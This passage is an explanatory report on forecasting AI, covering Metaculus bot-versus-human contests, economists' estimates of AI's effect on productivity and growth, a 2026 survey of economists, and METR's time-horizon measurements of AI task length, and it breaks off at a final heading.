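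Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by running contests between bots and its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Ten Pros answer some of the same questions as the bots during the same season, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It then combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, and compares the two. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. For example, the bots would score about −20 if they gave 57% to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 70%.

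| Contest | Bot team's average score against Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros' lead was no longer statistically significant in either 2026 contest. In July, Good Judgment had cited these contests as evidence that Pros won "by a large margin", but the 2026 scores don't support that. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the best individual forecasters were still Pros, who took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, probably because most of the extra bots were less skilled than the top ten.

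Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions is harder to answer. Its clients ask about new political situations with little data, while many benchmark questions concern prices, sports or the weather. The Metaculus questions cover a wider range, but those in the spring contest all resolved within about five months. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions that resolve within a few months, but it would have made the forecasts for MATH in 2022 even worse.

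## Economists' models and forecasts of AI's effect on work and growth

Economists' forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points. The low forecasts usually come from listing tasks that AI can speed up and calculating how much cheaper the economy's output would become. The highest are based on the assumption that machines will eventually do nearly all work, including research.

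### Scoring tasks for exposure

Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues produced the best-known list for language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They used O\*NET, the database of occupations that Frey and Osborne had used ten years earlier, but they asked how much time AI would save on a task, where Frey and Osborne had asked whether a machine could do the whole job. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, gave each task one of three labels:

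- directly exposed, if a chatbot could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality
- exposed with extra software, if a chatbot alone could not do this but a program built on top of it could
- not exposed

The paper's middle measure counts a directly exposed task as 1, a task that needs extra software as 0.5, and any other task as 0. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks. If two are directly exposed and four need extra software, the job's exposure is (2 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 40%.

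By this measure, about 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were. If the tasks that need extra software count in full, the 19% becomes 49%. Most of that software did not exist in 2023, so the higher figure depends on the raters' guesses about what programmers could make. The scores also leave out cost, so a task counts as exposed even if the AI would cost more than the worker's time.

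### From exposure to a headline

In March 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, a figure that newspapers still repeat. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists their assumptions. Briggs and Kodnani judged that AI could do 13 of O\*NET's 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They left out physical and outdoor work. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half of the tasks were exposed, and help workers in jobs where 10% to 49% were.

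On these assumptions, AI would replace 7% of American workers, help 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The 300 million figure is a sum of parts of jobs, so four people who each have a quarter of their work exposed add one job to the total, even if all four keep their jobs. The bank's estimate of displacement was therefore far smaller than its headline suggested, and it depended on an arbitrary cut-off, as did the 2013 estimate of 47%.

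Briggs and Kodnani also forecast that AI would raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, and world output by 7%. But the ten years begin only after widespread adoption. In their historical examples, the productivity boom came about 20 years after the technology was invented, when half of businesses were using it. Slow growth in 2026 is therefore consistent with the forecast, and there is no fixed date by which it could be proved wrong.

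The International Monetary Fund's headline, which MIT Sloan quotes, is that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide. The IMF compares the abilities an occupation needs with those AI has, and counts the occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so about half of all occupations are highly exposed however capable AI is. The share of workers in these occupations depends on the kind of work a country does, and is about 60% in rich countries. The measure is useful for comparing countries, but a general improvement in AI wouldn't change it. The IMF also expected AI to help workers in roughly half of the exposed jobs in rich countries, but left this out of the headline.

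### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses exposure to AI to forecast total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, first circulated the paper in April 2024. It relies on Hulten's theorem. For example, if tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs become 15% cheaper, the same output costs 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% less, so TFP rises by about 0.75%.

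To get the two numbers, Acemoglu multiplied four:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with different inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | 50% |
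| Saving in labour cost on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu took the first number from *GPTs are GPTs*. The second comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs AI would be worth using for only 23% of the tasks it could help with. Multiplying the two gives his estimate that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years. The 27% is the average of a 14% gain among customer service agents and a 40% gain in an experiment on professional writing.

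Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year gain to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success. Diagnosing a cough is hard because the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances and the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was right. Acemoglu expected AI to imitate the average person on hard tasks but not to do better.

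Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed three of the four inputs. They noted that the share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable would stay at 23% for a decade only if AI stopped getting cheaper. If its cost falls by 22% a year, as the price of computing had, about half of the exposed tasks become profitable within ten years. If it falls by 50% a year, about 80% do. They also added an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, and used the later, higher gain of about 25% for the customer service agents. These two changes raised the average saving to 40%.

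Their estimate is nearly ten times Acemoglu's because they use higher values for three inputs that are multiplied together: exposure (3.0 times his), profitability (2.2 times) and cost savings (1.5 times). The exposure figure of 60% is the weakest of the three. It comes from the ability-based method that the IMF uses, so it measures the share of workers in occupations with above-average exposure, not the share of the economy's tasks that AI can speed up. With Acemoglu's exposure figure of 19.9% and their other two changes, the gain is 0.23 percentage points a year.

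Aghion and Bunel tried every combination of plausible inputs and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points. They also compared AI with earlier technologies, which doesn't require a list of tasks. Productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points when factories adopted electric motors in the 1920s, and American growth rose by 0.8 points when businesses adopted computers and the internet after 1995. If AI resembles either, it will add a similar amount. This method assumes that AI is as important as electricity, which is disputed, but it shows that economies have absorbed new technologies at that speed before.

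### Which inputs have changed

Evidence since 2024 most clearly supports a higher value for the first input. The 2023 raters judged what GPT-4 could do, with or without extra software. AI agents now complete many tasks that take a person several hours, so they can speed up much work that the raters marked as unexposed. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP.

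The 23% figure is probably too low as well. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, far faster than the decline Aghion and Bunel assumed. Companies don't save all of this, because they tend to buy more capable models, which use more computation for each task. The evidence on cost savings is less clear. Penn Wharton assumed savings of about 25% at present, rising to 40% over several decades. Labour's share of American output has hardly moved, and was about 55% in 2025.

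Even so, most later official estimates stayed low, partly because they reused Acemoglu's inputs. The IMF's 2025 estimate for Europe, about 0.2 points a year, used his figures of 19.9%, 23% and 27%. Penn Wharton raised the exposed share but kept the 23%, and got 0.15 points a year up to 2035. Optimists also borrowed inputs. The Bank for International Settlements predicted that AI would make GDP almost 30% higher after ten years, but it had assumed an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year, partly based on Goldman Sachs's forecast. Agreement among these institutions is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

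Nobody can yet tell from the productivity statistics which estimate is best. American TFP grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025. An extra 0.07 points would be too small to detect in that figure, and it would take years to distinguish an extra 0.68 points from normal fluctuations.

The formula also covers only existing goods and services. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claimed to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but dismissed its effect on research in one sentence. It argues that making research more reliant on computing could double productivity growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why research matters so much by comparing two inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, and then growth returned to its old rate. The microscope's effect lasted much longer because it helped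 scientists make further discoveries. Aghion and Bunel also left research out of their figures, so they thought 0.68 might be a lower bound.

### The argument for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed a dozen arguments about AI and explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They defined explosive growth as about ten times the rate now typical of the richest economies, or 20% to 30% a year. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

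The argument starts from the limit that people place on growth today. A company can buy more machines, but each one adds less when there is nobody to run it, and higher output doesn't produce more workers. If machines could do all the work, an economy could build everything it needed to expand. In the simplest model of this kind, output is

Y = A × K

where K is the value of all machines, including computers and robots, and A is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year after paying for repairs and replacements. If people invest a share s of output in new machines, K grows at the rate s × A. With s = 20% and A = 0.3, it grows by 6% a year. That is more than twice the recent growth rate of the American economy, before anyone has had a new idea.

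New ideas raise A. Suppose that 10% more research raises A by 3%. Today the amount of research depends on the number of researchers, and if that number grows by 3% a year, A grows by 0.9%. When machines do the research, it grows along with K, at 6% a year, so A grows by 1.8%. A higher A then makes K grow faster, which speeds up research and raises A faster still. The growth rate of A is 0.3 × s × A, and solving this gives

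A(t) = 0.3 / (1 − t/T), with T = 1 / (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 56 years

In this example, output grows by 7.8% a year at first, by 15.6% after 28 years and by 31% after 42 years. In year 56 growth becomes infinite, which can't happen, so the model must fail before then. The dispute is about how much earlier it fails. Sceptics gain little by arguing that ideas are getting harder to find. Even if 10% more research raised A by only 1%, growth in this model would become infinite after 167 years.

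In 2023 Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed many models of this type and worked out when automation produces faster and faster growth. They emphasise the condition that AI automates both production and research. Korinek and Donghyun Suh also modelled the effect on wages. If machines can do every task within 20 years, growth in their model reaches about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. Everyone still has a job, because wages drop until it is worth employing people, but their work is worth no more than that of the machines that could replace them.

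Epoch AI's GATE model of 2025 adds estimates of how much compute automation needs. With its default settings, the model projects that the world economy will be growing by 30% a year by 2035. Erdil, its lead author, said that he didn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years. The model also implies that an ideal planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI worldwide in 2025. Five of the largest American technology companies spent about $450 billion on all their capital investment that year. This gap doesn't refute the model as a forecast, because the $25 trillion isn't a prediction of actual spending, but real investors evidently did not expect what it projects.

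### Bottlenecks

Most economists who doubt explosive growth point to the tasks that machines would do last. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue that growth may depend on what is essential but hard to improve. They take this idea from William Baumol, who noticed that as factories became more productive, a growing share of spending went to services such as health care and teaching, where productivity hardly rose.

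How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily people can replace one kind of work with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if replacement is impossible and rises as it becomes easier. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (a/X + b/H)

where X is the amount of automated work, H is the amount of human work, and a and b are their shares of cost at the start. If automated work becomes unlimited, a/X falls to zero and output can't exceed H/b. When humans start with 10% of the cost, output can rise at most tenfold. When they start with 1%, it can rise a hundredfold.

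Bottlenecks of this size would still allow very fast growth for a long time, since a tenfold rise over 20 years is 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly complain that many critics of explosive growth name a limit without showing that it is low. But with an elasticity of 0.2, the maximum rise is only about threefold if human work starts at 1% of costs, and less than twofold if it starts at 10%. Nobody has measured the elasticity in an economy where machines do 99% of the work, so both sides rely on values from an economy very unlike the one they are predicting. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this as a reason not to put much confidence in their estimate of even odds.

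*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last bottleneck will be checking. Even if AI does 99% of the work, people must check the results, and their time is limited. That seems right for much of medicine and law, but less so for mathematics and programming, where computers can do a lot of the checking.

Bottlenecks may also move as AI takes over more tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, by contrast, slowly improving human labour holds growth back even when AI can automate both production and research.

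AI Frontiers judged in May 2026 that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. In most American industries, fewer than 10% of firms were using AI, and neither patents per researcher nor the time needed to approve a drug had improved. Since then AI has solved several famous problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that it can produce new ideas. But mathematics requires no laboratories, clinical trials or factories, so it has fewer bottlenecks than almost any other field.

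### The 2026 survey of economists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups what they expected for the American economy. From October 2025 to February 2026 they collected answers from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete. Only 3% of invited experts finished it, so the researchers gave more weight to answers from the kinds of economist who had replied least often.

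Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
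- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Part of the slow scenario may already have happened. Within months of the survey, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours about half the time. However, METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work and don't test physical chores such as loading a dishwasher.

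The respondents then forecast the economy four times, once with no assumption about AI and once for each scenario. The table shows each group's median forecasts with no assumption and with rapid progress, treating the two groups of AI experts as one. GDP growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049. The participation rate, about 62% at the time of the survey, is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

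| Group | GDP growth | GDP growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists forecast growth of 2.5% for the years up to 2030, or 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. The overall forecast is only slightly above the 2.4% of the previous five years, although they thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not. The reason they gave most often for expecting such a small increase was that companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips.

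The forecasts for rapid progress are more surprising. The median economist expected that machines that surpass people at most work would produce slower growth than the United States had from 1951 to 1973, when it averaged about 4%. No group's median was close to 30%. The survey showed respondents charts of past data as they answered, and Karger and colleagues think this may have kept the forecasts too close to historical rates. Individual economists were also very unsure, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

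Part of the expected fall in participation comes from the population getting older. With slow AI progress, economists expected a rate of 59.2% in 2050, 2.8 points below the current 62%. With rapid progress, they expected a fall of 7 points, so AI accounts for the other 4.2 points, or 60% of the fall. Karger and colleagues round this to "roughly half", or about 10 million jobs. The calculation assumes that AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario, and that the scenarios differ only in AI.

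Economists expected unemployment of 6% in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. They evidently thought that most people who lost work would stop looking for it and so would not be counted as unemployed. They also expected workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 45%, while the typical household's income rose by about a quarter after inflation.

Karger and colleagues found no relationship between an occupation's exposure score in *GPTs are GPTs* and the proportion of economists who expected the occupation to grow. Economists also expected the share of workers in white-collar jobs to stay at about 20% under rapid AI progress and the blue-collar share to fall from 13% to 8%, even though language models mostly do white-collar work. Either economists don't think exposure predicts displacement, or they gave exposure little thought when ranking the occupations.

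### What the experts disagree about

Two economists may give different forecasts of growth because one expects better AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues imagined picking a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from the range that this forecaster gave. The variance of the outcome has four parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, F)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + E[Var(E[Y | S] | F)] + Var(E[E[Y | S] | F])

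Y is the outcome, S the scenario, F the forecaster, and E an average. The table lists the parts in the same order, with two invented examples beside the economists' real answers. Each example has two forecasters, whose ranges within each scenario have a variance of 1. In the "different odds" example, both forecasters expect growth of 4% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress an 80% chance and the other 20%. In the "different effects" example, both forecasters give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect growth of 2% without it, but one expects 6% with it and the other 2%.

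| Part of the variance | Different odds | Different effects | Economists: growth to 2030 | Economists: participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario | 50% | 25% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about a scenario's effects | 0% | 50% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 32% | 25% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's odds | 18% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

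Most of the variance in the economists' actual answers comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Almost all the rest comes from disagreement about AI's effects. For economic growth to 2030, that disagreement is about 50 times as large as disagreement about the odds of rapid AI progress.

Economists do disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of less than 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. But disagreement about the odds adds little to the variance in growth forecasts if people expect similar growth in each scenario. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 45%, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.4 points, which produces a variance of 0.04, compared with a total variance of 2.2 in the economists' forecasts.

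Karger and colleagues also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because they hadn't asked for a range for each. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate, the calculation counts the difference between their forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, so merging them probably explains only a small part of the result. People may also have imagined different things when they read "rapid", as Karger and colleagues acknowledge.

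Cunningham, an economist who has compared the published forecasts, had concluded the opposite in 2025: "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). The models described above support this. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects 4.6% of tasks in ten years, while in Korinek and Suh's, machines do all tasks in twenty. If either side adopted the other's assumption about AI, much of the gap between 0.07 and 18 points would disappear.

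The two findings are compatible because they concern different groups of forecasts. The extreme forecasts come from people with extreme assumptions about AI, few of whom answered the survey. The rapid scenario is also weaker than the assumption in the explosive models. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, but the bottleneck argument shows that much can depend on the remaining ones.

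Some economists may not have fully imagined the rapid scenario either. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. On reflection, Cunningham thought that this might happen and that the economy would "go bananas" if it did. If the survey's respondents had the same difficulty, some of their apparent disagreement about economics came from a failure to picture the AI.

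One later result favours Karger and colleagues. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its experts thought rapid progress more likely than the original respondents did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

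## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

The 2026 survey of economists described its scenarios partly by the length of the programming jobs that AI could do. METR has tracked a similar measure, called the time horizon, since March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it is tempting to extend the line.

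### From timed tasks to a doubling time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

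METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they could, and recorded more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. METR had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

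P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the probability is 80%. In the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

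These curves are quite flat. A model with a horizon of 320 minutes and a β of 0.86 would complete 81% of one-hour tasks, 41% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 16-hour tasks.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of h against the models' release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. A set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon without changing the slope much.

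A two-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The AI itself usually needs less time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

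The 80% horizon isn't measured separately, because two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve (METR, 2026). If a model improves on the hardest tasks but not on the easy ones, its curve becomes flatter and may cross 80% at a shorter length than before.

### Three doubling times, three forecasts

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The best model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes.

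Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, which is 402 days before the end of 2026. With a doubling time of 131 days, the forecast for the end of 2026 is 320 × 2^(402/131), or about 2,700 minutes. The other two trends give very different forecasts.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.1 | 22 hours |
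| Since 2023 | 131 days | 3.1 | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.5 | 122 hours |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the middle forecast could be anywhere from 24 to 102 hours even if the doubling time is exactly right.

The long trend uses the most data, but it depends on models such as GPT-2 that nobody would now use as an agent, and METR didn't retest the three oldest models on the new tasks. The trend since 2024 describes current methods better but rests on few models. Kwa and colleagues had already found a faster trend for 2024 and early 2025, but had little confidence in it because it came from only seven models. Statistical tests don't settle which trend to extrapolate. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data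 equally well but give very different forecasts.

Forecasters had recently overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning might raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 had been faster than the long-run trend, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, but there had been no big jump.

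Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 was moderate. If the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would bring the horizon to Cotra's 24 hours.

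That estimate alone was too imprecise to refute the forecast. Cotra was more impressed by how many of the longest tasks the model could do, and by reports of agents writing a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

### Why measurements above 16 hours became unreliable

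On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Its longest tasks took about 30 hours, but few took more than eight.

With a β of 0.86, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 64% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon completes 77%. On 20 such tasks, that is about 13 successes against 15. A doubling of the horizon, which represents several months of progress, can therefore depend on two or three tasks, and one of them may have a faulty scoring program or a badly estimated length.

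Analytical choices that once made little difference also begin to matter. In a March note, METR (2026) described a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

Cotra doubts that time horizons still work as a measure for projects of several weeks, so the obvious solution of adding longer tasks may not work. Five people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to split, and a project of several years nearly always needs splitting. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, and many long software projects may be more like a collection of short tasks than they look.

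If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by having some agents assign work to others. The horizon would then suddenly become very long. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

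### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new measurements on 20 November 2026, using much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the main results: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

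These two figures fit the earlier data. Opus 4.5's horizon had to double 2.9 times to reach a 40-hour working week. At that rate, this takes ten and a half months, which gives early October 2026. Extending the same rate to the end of December gives about 67 hours, between the two faster forecasts in the table. The doubling time of 196 days now looks much too long. Cotra's January median was also too low, since 40 hours was the 80th percentile of that forecast. The comparison is approximate because METR changed the tasks in between.

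In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would have a horizon of one working month (167 hours), a length they chose partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. The long-run trend gave mid-2029, and the faster recent trend gave 2027 or even late 2026. With the update, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in October 2026 to about one working month around May 2027, after two more doublings at 3.6 months each.

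Models did worse where the work required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because a researcher who picks a new direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good one.

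Models are improving at this work too. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That bar must be lower than producing something METR would use. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends in hard-to-check work. This limits the chart's use in forecasting AI taking over AI research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

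### Errors in the human times

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the human completion times used to calculate it, and METR has measured few of these for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts estimated the lengths of 29% of all 228 tasks.

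*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves would be 2.3 times too long or too short if all the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

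METR averages the times of successful attempts only, which tends to underestimate how long tasks take people. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records a two-hour task, although the typical professional evidently needs longer. Including the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors of this size change forecast dates only modestly. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it shifts the date when AI reaches any given horizon by a little over four months. An error in the doubling time matters more, because its effect grows with the length of the forecast.

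ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could change the estimated doubling time but couldn't test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times it recorded for those tasks would be too short. Recent models' horizons would then be too low compared with older models', and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

### What a doubling is worth

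The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, but still preferred them.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced ln t in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to data from 26 models. For most lengths the curve was close to a straight line, but between 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, which means that half-hour tasks are hardly any harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five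 hours, although both appear as tenfold rises on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's new curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the usual method did, on all twelve measures they tried. It substantially changed the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian didn't challenge the exponential growth. Their estimates of the models' underlying ability, on a suitable scale, were almost identical to METR's published horizons.

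They also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length once tasks take weeks, which is more troubling for extrapolation. Horizons could shoot up after a small improvement in AI if difficulty levels off again, or stall while AI keeps improving if difficulty rises steeply.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say whether AI is "really" improving exponentially. METR's exponential does depend partly on its units. The lengths of its tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so if the share of tasks that AI solves rises at a steady rate, the horizon in hours will grow exponentially, whether the fitted curve is logistic or something else. The objection is a good reason not to describe a doubled horizon as doubled ability. But to forecast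 when AI will complete 100-hour software tasks, a forecaster needs only the trend in hours to continue, even if equal increases in hours are not equal gains in ability.

### Tidy tasks and real work

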